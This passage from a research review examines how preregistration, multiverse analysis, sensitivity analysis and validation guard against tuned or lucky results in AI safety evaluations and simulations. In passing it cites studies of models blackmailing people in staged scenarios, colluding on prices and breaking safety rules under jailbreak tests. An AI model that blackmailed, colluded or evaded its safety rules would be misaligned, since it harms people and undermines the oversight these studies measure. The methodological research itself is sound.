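Gringras also listed 29 choices in the analysis that could have been made differently. The registered plan was to run about 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the main specification curve varied only three of the choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include and how to count unreadable answers. That made 18 specifications, and map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all of them. A broader exploratory curve varied nine choices, for 384 specifications. Of the 256 that included map-reduce, 91% showed a significant reduction in safety.

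The harm from map-reduce is therefore a robust finding for these models and benchmarks. The effect of the scaffold that adds a critic is much less settled. Safety decreased slightly in the main analysis, but 74.2% of specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement.

### When the plan itself is wrong

The registered sycophancy questions did not measure sycophancy, because a model could not flatter anyone by answering them. They came from the self-awareness category of a collection of model-written tests, and were about things like whether the model uses a "self-attention mechanism".

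Gringras noticed the mistake after some data collection had begun, registered an addendum with 500 proper sycophancy questions, and kept the original questions as a test of factual knowledge (the "facts about AI" in the table above). This was a good way to handle it, because readers can see the original plan, the correction and both sets of results. The new questions can't have inflated the main finding, because map-reduce barely changed the sycophancy score, so including them made the overall loss smaller.

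The mistake shows, though, that preregistering a measure does not establish that it measures the right thing. A reviewer of a registered report might have caught the error by reading a few of the questions.

Other departures from the registered plans were messier. A configuration error halved the registered token limit for the scaffolds. A second registration specified new questions for a follow-up experiment, but all 600 also appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. Gringras discloses this and treats the follow-up as descriptive.

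An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, described the comparison of question formats as preregistered and confirmatory. The October 2026 paper calls it exploratory because Gringras came up with the design after seeing the main results, though Gringras froze it before collecting data for it. The reported format difference on the bias benchmark also changed, from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the paper. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both versions, so only the multiple-choice score changed.

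A preregistered plan can specify a scoring method, but the code may still implement it incorrectly. The post describes a bug in the program that read the answers, which created a false 48-point gap on one benchmark. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

Preregistration preserved the failed predictions. Gringras made four predictions about particular benchmarks, and the data supported only one, that the critic would reduce sycophancy. The post says the plan prevented anyone from quietly rearranging the results afterwards.

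### Is it pointless when experiments are cheap?

John Horton and colleagues think that preregistration suits experiments that are expensive to repeat. For cheap ones, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro quotes them on how little simulations cost, but argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because unreported searches are easier. Reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, and medical researchers now widely endorse registering such reviews in advance for the same reason.

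Horton and colleagues are partly right, because anyone who suspects a lucky result can rerun a cheap experiment. But a rerun normally uses the original prompt and settings, so it repeats the choice of operating point. Publishing the code has the same limitation. Other people could search for settings where the finding fails, but as Vaccaro points out, reviewers with deadlines rarely will. The original team already knows which versions it tried, so it can disclose them with almost no effort.

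When a simulation costs very little to run, testing and reporting hundreds of settings may be more informative than preregistering one setting. Preregistration is more valuable when each run is expensive, as in long tasks with costly models, because nobody can afford to test every setting.

### What if researchers pilot in secret?

A team could try 50 prompts, register the one that worked and present the next run as a first test. Vaccaro answers that the template requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs. A team could still hide them, but only by making a specific false statement, which shared logs and raw outputs might expose.

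If researchers choose a prompt because it did well in a pilot, the damage depends on whether the registered run produces new data. When outputs vary randomly from run to run, a new run will usually reveal that the prompt looked good only by luck. But at temperature 0, a model given the same prompt tends to produce the same answer, so the registered run could be almost a copy of the pilot and repeat the lucky result nearly every time. Plans for such experiments should therefore require new scenarios or questions as well as new runs.

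If an effect is real but occurs only at unusual settings, new data collected at those settings would not show how narrow it is. Only an honest account of the pilot runs, or tests at other settings, would show that.

### Does it discourage discovery?

Some important findings about AI models come from noticing something nobody expected, and critics worry that a fixed plan discourages this. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore, as long as they say so and test what they find in a new preregistered study.

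The examples so far support Vaccaro. Gringras found the effect of question format while trying to explain another result. Domingos and Han noticed how players respond to unsafe opponents only after finding no support for their preregistered hypotheses. Neither plan prevented the discovery, but each finding still needs the second study Vaccaro recommends.

A plan can also leave out the result that actually occurs. In one of Zhao's experiments, the registered question was whether extra length hurts more when each step depends on the one before. It did by 5.9 percentage points, but in log-odds the difference clearly went the other way. Zhao had planned to use both measures, but the table of possible conclusions had no entry for this outcome. Zhao could have claimed success by counting only the percentage points, and instead called the result inconclusive. Registering both measures exposed the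 conflict but couldn't show which measure was right.

### Is one registered setting any less arbitrary?

Vaccaro accepts that a registered design is still one of many possible designs. Domingos and Han's null result at 60% and 90% risk, for example, is weak evidence about other risk levels. Registration only rules out that they picked those two levels after seeing what people did.

Vaccaro suggests registering a multiverse instead. The researchers list the models, prompts and parameter ranges in advance, and say how they will combine the results, for example as a specification curve or by reporting the worst case. In the example with the accounting error, the team could run both conditions on every story within the 10% to 90% range and report all the differences. This would take more runs but would show whether the effect depends on the story. The researchers still have to choose the list,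 but they can't choose it to suit the results because they don't have them yet.

### Plans that researchers hash themselves

Some researchers don't deposit their plan in a registry. They keep the file and compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one letter of the file changes. If they publish the hash and later release the file, anyone can check that the two match.

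Zhao hashed the plans for all four experiments and acknowledges that the hashes identify the files "but do not certify when they were written". A researcher could run an experiment first, then write a plan that fits the results and hash it. The only evidence that the plan came first is the researcher's own records.

A hash also doesn't show whether the researchers wrote other plans. A team could write ten plans with different predictions, hash them all and publish only the plan whose prediction came true. Publishing each hash before the first run, with a date recorded by another organisation, would show that the plan existed by then, but the team could still reveal only the successful one. Even a public registry certifies only when it received the plan, so researchers could have run the simulation the day before.

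The best protection against missing plans is a full list of studies. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, which examines how much a small game-playing program loses by deciding slowly and how much by deciding badly. They too hashed their plans locally, but they list every study in the project, including exploratory, failed and withdrawn ones.

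The list changes how one of their results looks. They built an emulator to reproduce the timing of live games and required it to match at least 85% of recorded games for each of three players. The emulator narrowly failed the first check. They revised the criterion and it failed again, for one of the three players. They then recorded extra timing information and revised the criterion once more, and the emulator matched all 75 games. A reader who saw only the third check would think the emulator had passed at the first attempt. The complete record still supports the emulator, since the earlier failures mostly concerned the exact moment a game ended, but it is less impressive than 75 matches out of 75 would be alone.

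Shin and colleagues also withheld the results of one study, which had already run for 1,500 games, because of the terms of an outside service they had used. They had committed in their plan to report the results whatever they were, and they list the omission as a deviation. The hash and the list of deviations could not force them to publish those results, but without the list, nobody outside the team would have known that the study existed.

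## Which remedy catches which problem, and how widely is each used?

None of the four remedies deals with every problem that tuning can cause. The table rates each remedy against five of them.

| Problem | Calibration and validation | Sensitivity analysis | Multiverse analysis | Preregistration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes, with new data |
| Unrepresentative operating point | Yes, with data on real cases | Partly | Partly | No |
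| Sign reversal | Partly | Yes, for numerical settings | Yes, for the options listed | No |
| Wrong structural assumption | Yes, with suitable data | No | Partly | No |
| Unreported trials | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Preregistration works best against selection on noise, because a lucky result will rarely recur in new runs. A multiverse analysis does nearly as well if the researchers compare the whole set of results with what chance would produce. In a sensitivity analysis, a lucky result may show up as a spike that neighbouring settings don't share, but a coarse sweep could miss it. Validation exposes a lucky result only when the real data are precise enough to contradict it.

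Only validation can catch an **unrepresentative operating point**, because only validation can show which settings resemble reality. Sensitivity analysis shows how far the result depends on the numerical settings, but not which values are realistic. Multiverse analysis has the same limitation for choices such as the wording of a prompt. Preregistration doesn't help, since researchers can choose an unrealistic setting in advance.

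**Sign reversal.** Sensitivity analysis can find the value of a numerical parameter at which an effect changes direction, and multiverse analysis can find the stories or models that reverse it. Validation confirms the direction only in the cases the data cover. A preregistered test at one setting does not show the direction at other settings.

Validation is the strongest check for a wrong structural assumption. In one case, video of a real crowd showed that simulated people were walking the wrong way under all 512 settings. Sensitivity analysis changes the numbers within a structure but not the structure itself. A multiverse analysis can include rival structures, but only those that somebody thought of. Preregistration records the assumption without testing it.

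Validation and sensitivity analysis start from a finished simulation, so they don't reveal how many unreported trials came before it. A multiverse analysis makes hidden trials matter less because readers see many settings, but researchers can still leave out inconvenient settings. Preregistration makes it harder to hide trials run after the registration date, but readers learn about earlier trials only if the researchers disclose them.

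The most useful combination is probably a preregistered multiverse, plus whatever validation the available data allow.

### What do the remedies cost?

Preregistration needs almost no computing but takes planning time, perhaps a few days for a staged scenario and more if a journal reviews the plan. Validation also needs little computing, but someone has to find or collect the data, where any exist.

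Sensitivity and multiverse analysis mainly require computer time, and the amount varies enormously. A race model with a formula takes seconds, and the amount is still manageable for small language models. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three models on five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias, hate speech and needless refusals. It varied the prompt template, sampling method, number of worked examples and scoring method, which gave 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration. This took 1,764 passes through benchmarks of about 300 questions each, with models that fit on consumer hardware.

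On every benchmark, changing the configuration could reverse which of two models scored better. On the test of needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared, and five remained when Li and colleagues kept only the more standard configurations. They fixed the rules for including configurations before seeing the results, so they could not add odd ones afterwards to produce a reversal. The models were small, and larger ones might be more stable.

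Simulated societies cost far more. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations of social networks with up to 4,096 language-model agents. They varied seven settings, which allowed 1,024 combinations, and drew the settings for each simulation at random. Each simulation took between 2 and 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so the total was between about 1,200 and 6,500 hours. At $2 an hour, that would be roughly $2,400 to $13,000, which is affordable for a company but a lot for a student.

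Across the sweep's 595 runs, the choice of underlying language model mattered most, while adding a biased news account had no measurable effect. These results show which choices deserve attention, but they can't fill the table's validation column, because Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues had no human data on how opinions should change in such a network. They warn against using their opinion measures to call one set of settings more realistic than another.

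### How often do researchers validate their simulations?

The best count comes from a neighbouring field. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers in which language models play interacting people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and 22, including those 15, used no other kind as a main method. Some researchers had a language model do the judging. None of the 35 carried out the sensitivity analysis the reviewers considered necessary, and most drew their conclusions from a single run.

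Comparing a simulation with real data did not always help, because researchers often compared the wrong thing. Researchers usually build simulated social networks to test how algorithms or platform features affect users. Larooij and Törnberg found that these researchers tended to check whether the simulated text resembled real posts, although the conclusions depended on how and when users react to each other. A simulation can produce realistic posts and still be useless for testing those effects.

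The review covers papers found by March 2025, and few of them concern AI risk. Practice may have improved since, but a year later Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues still described the validation gap as heavily under-addressed.

### How well do safety evaluations report uncertainty?

When researchers omit the random error from their results, readers can't check for even the simplest of the five problems. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined tests of whether people can get models to break their safety rules. Common datasets had only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies used as few as 40. With 150 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so many comparisons between models or methods would be inconclusive. Beyer and colleagues say papers rarely report this uncertainty, but they don't give a count. They also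 say most papers report an attack at one operating point, typically the one with the highest success rate.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, an August 2026 review, found that 21 of 28 reported results from AI fairness tests had no measure of variability.

Papers often leave out basic settings too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 academic papers that evaluate AI in any subject, not just safety. Among those that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed anywhere in the paper whether it was on. Readers of the rest can't reconstruct the settings used or judge whether they were sensible.

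### How common is preregistration?

Nobody seems to have published a count of preregistered studies in AI safety. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", which is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

Preregistration is still uncommon in psychology after more than a decade of campaigning, so it would be surprising if AI safety had done better. *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* examined two random samples of 200 articles published in 2022 and found an accessible preregistration for 7% of articles across the field and 14% of those in prominent journals.

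Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 at which reviewers assessed plans before the authors had results. The first volume of proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contains 23 papers besides the preface. The second contains three, according to the computer science bibliography dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The series page, dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists no later edition. The organisers had reported requests to repeat the first workshop, so the short second volume may not mean that interest collapsed, but the format clearly didn't become standard.

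Two papers show that preregistration is practical. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), on safety instructions in groups of language models, reports one exploratory study followed by three registered ones. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses a registered design of 4,320 runs to examine a benchmark for AI agents. In a later experiment, the researchers piloted a model from another company, and in 120 runs it showed none of the failures they were studying. They dropped the model, as their registered rule required, and disclosed the change.

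That rule saved money but removed the model in which the failure never appeared, leaving only models in which it might appear. The researchers acknowledge that their result still needs testing on an independent model.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations properly. This estimate is very rough because it rests on ten papers and one coder. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to 28%. A larger study is under way.

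### What do conferences and standards require?

The existing rules mostly concern reporting. According to Navaie, NeurIPS asks for code, data and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) as part of its reproducibility programme. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for AI companies' published reports on their models' chemical and biological risks. At a minimum, a company would have to give a measure of uncertainty with its summary results, and for full credit it would also have to state the number of runs. This would help readers spot a lucky result, but a company could report the number of runs without disclosing how many prompts its team tried first.

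Other proposals go further, but all are recommendations that nobody has to follow. Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers would also ask how many configurations the authors tested, and funders would consider making registration a condition of grants. Navaie proposes a code that would require registered hypotheses and at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. An undated forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, suggests linking a registry to a journal that would guarantee publication of null results.

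Besides giving advice, the UK government's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a widely used package for running evaluations. Shared software removes some arbitrary choices, but the choices built into each package differ. When Li and colleagues ran the same model through Inspect and two other packages with nominally identical settings, its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on a truthfulness test and 22.7 on a bias test. The packages were scoring slightly different things under the same name.

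### What did the main simulations of AI risk do?

The next table covers nine of the studies discussed in earlier sections. "Not reported" means the paper doesn't describe using the remedy, though the team may still have used it.

| Study | Calibration or validation | Sensitivity analysis | Alternative specifications | Preregistration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, AI race (2019) | Not reported | Formulas covering whole regions of settings | More developers, shared disasters | Not reported |
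| Domingos and Han, people in an AI race | Fitted an imitation model to people's choices | Strength of selection, mutation rate | Several regressions | Two hypotheses; one risk level added later |
| Pham and colleagues, language models in the same race | Compared with human players; tested one model's understanding | Three risk levels | Several models and cover stories | Not reported |
| Calvano and colleagues, price collusion | Not reported | Costs, demand, number of firms | Not reported | Not reported |
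| Carissimo and colleagues, price collusion | Not reported | A million pairs of learning settings | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, model collapse | Checked the theory in trained models | Model size, temperature | Three treatments of old data | Not reported |
| Anthropic, blackmail | Not reported | Not reported | Different goals, instructions and models | Not reported |
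| Payne, nuclear crises | Not reported | Not reported | Six stories, each either with or without a deadline | Not reported |
| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear decisions | Not reported | Not reported | Countries, framings, order of answers | Not reported |

The table covers nine prominent studies, not a random sample, so it can't show how common each remedy is in the field. Within the table, the choice of remedy fits how hard a study is to repeat. The widest sweeps are in the race and pricing models, where another run takes almost no computing. The language-model studies tried a handful of alternatives, usually changing one thing at a time. Only one study reports a preregistration, and it had to recruit and pay human participants.

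### Why is uptake low?

Cost and speed are the most obvious reasons. Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests let academic groups try ideas quickly, and that a large enough effect will show up even in a small sample. But they also point out that the saving is smaller than it looks, because if each paper uses its own subset of prompts, anyone comparing methods has to rerun the earlier ones.

Speed is a reasonable excuse for not running 600 simulations, but not for leaving out the number of prompts tried.

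Models also change faster than journals can review studies. *Frontier Lag* found that the median paper tested a model that trailed the best available at the time by 1.3 times the difference in capability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and that this gap was growing. Months spent reviewing a plan would widen it. Plans also go out of date. The last study in *Alignment Backfire* needed two registered updates because its models had to be replaced.

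*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses this turnover in models to limit p-hacking. Researchers develop their prompts on current models, then register the prompts, the analysis and a rule for choosing a model that doesn't exist yet. When a qualifying model comes out, they run the test on it. They can't have tuned the prompts on that model, and prompts tuned to push one model towards a result often fail on another.

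This idea is clever and needs few resources, and it would suit staged scenarios well. But as with the blackmail scenario, success on another model would not show that the story is representative, and researchers would have to keep the story out of the new model's training data. Failure would be ambiguous, because the original result might have been a fluke or the new model might really behave differently.

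Incentives probably matter more than speed or turnover. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues argue in *The pre-registration workshop* that machine learning rewards researchers for beating the best existing score, so they leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating them. AI safety more often rewards finding a striking behaviour, but the effect is similar. Openness can also put a team at a disadvantage. If one team reports that 180 of its 200 prompts produced nothing and another describes only the prompt that worked, the second paper looks stronger. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, which conferences and funders are better placed to solve than individual researchers.

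Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the objection to their position that machine learning has advanced rapidly despite noisy benchmarks. This objection is less convincing for research on risk, where mistakes are harder to discover. A team that wrongly believes it has improved a model will usually find out when people use it, but one that wrongly estimates how AI developers would behave in a race may find out too late or never.

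The remaining reason for skipping remedies is that many safety researchers want to demonstrate that a behaviour can occur. Anthropic's study, for example, set out to find any case of seriously harmful behaviour, so searching through hundreds of prompts was an appropriate method. Such studies can legitimately skip most of the remedies, as long as nobody reads their percentages as real-world rates.
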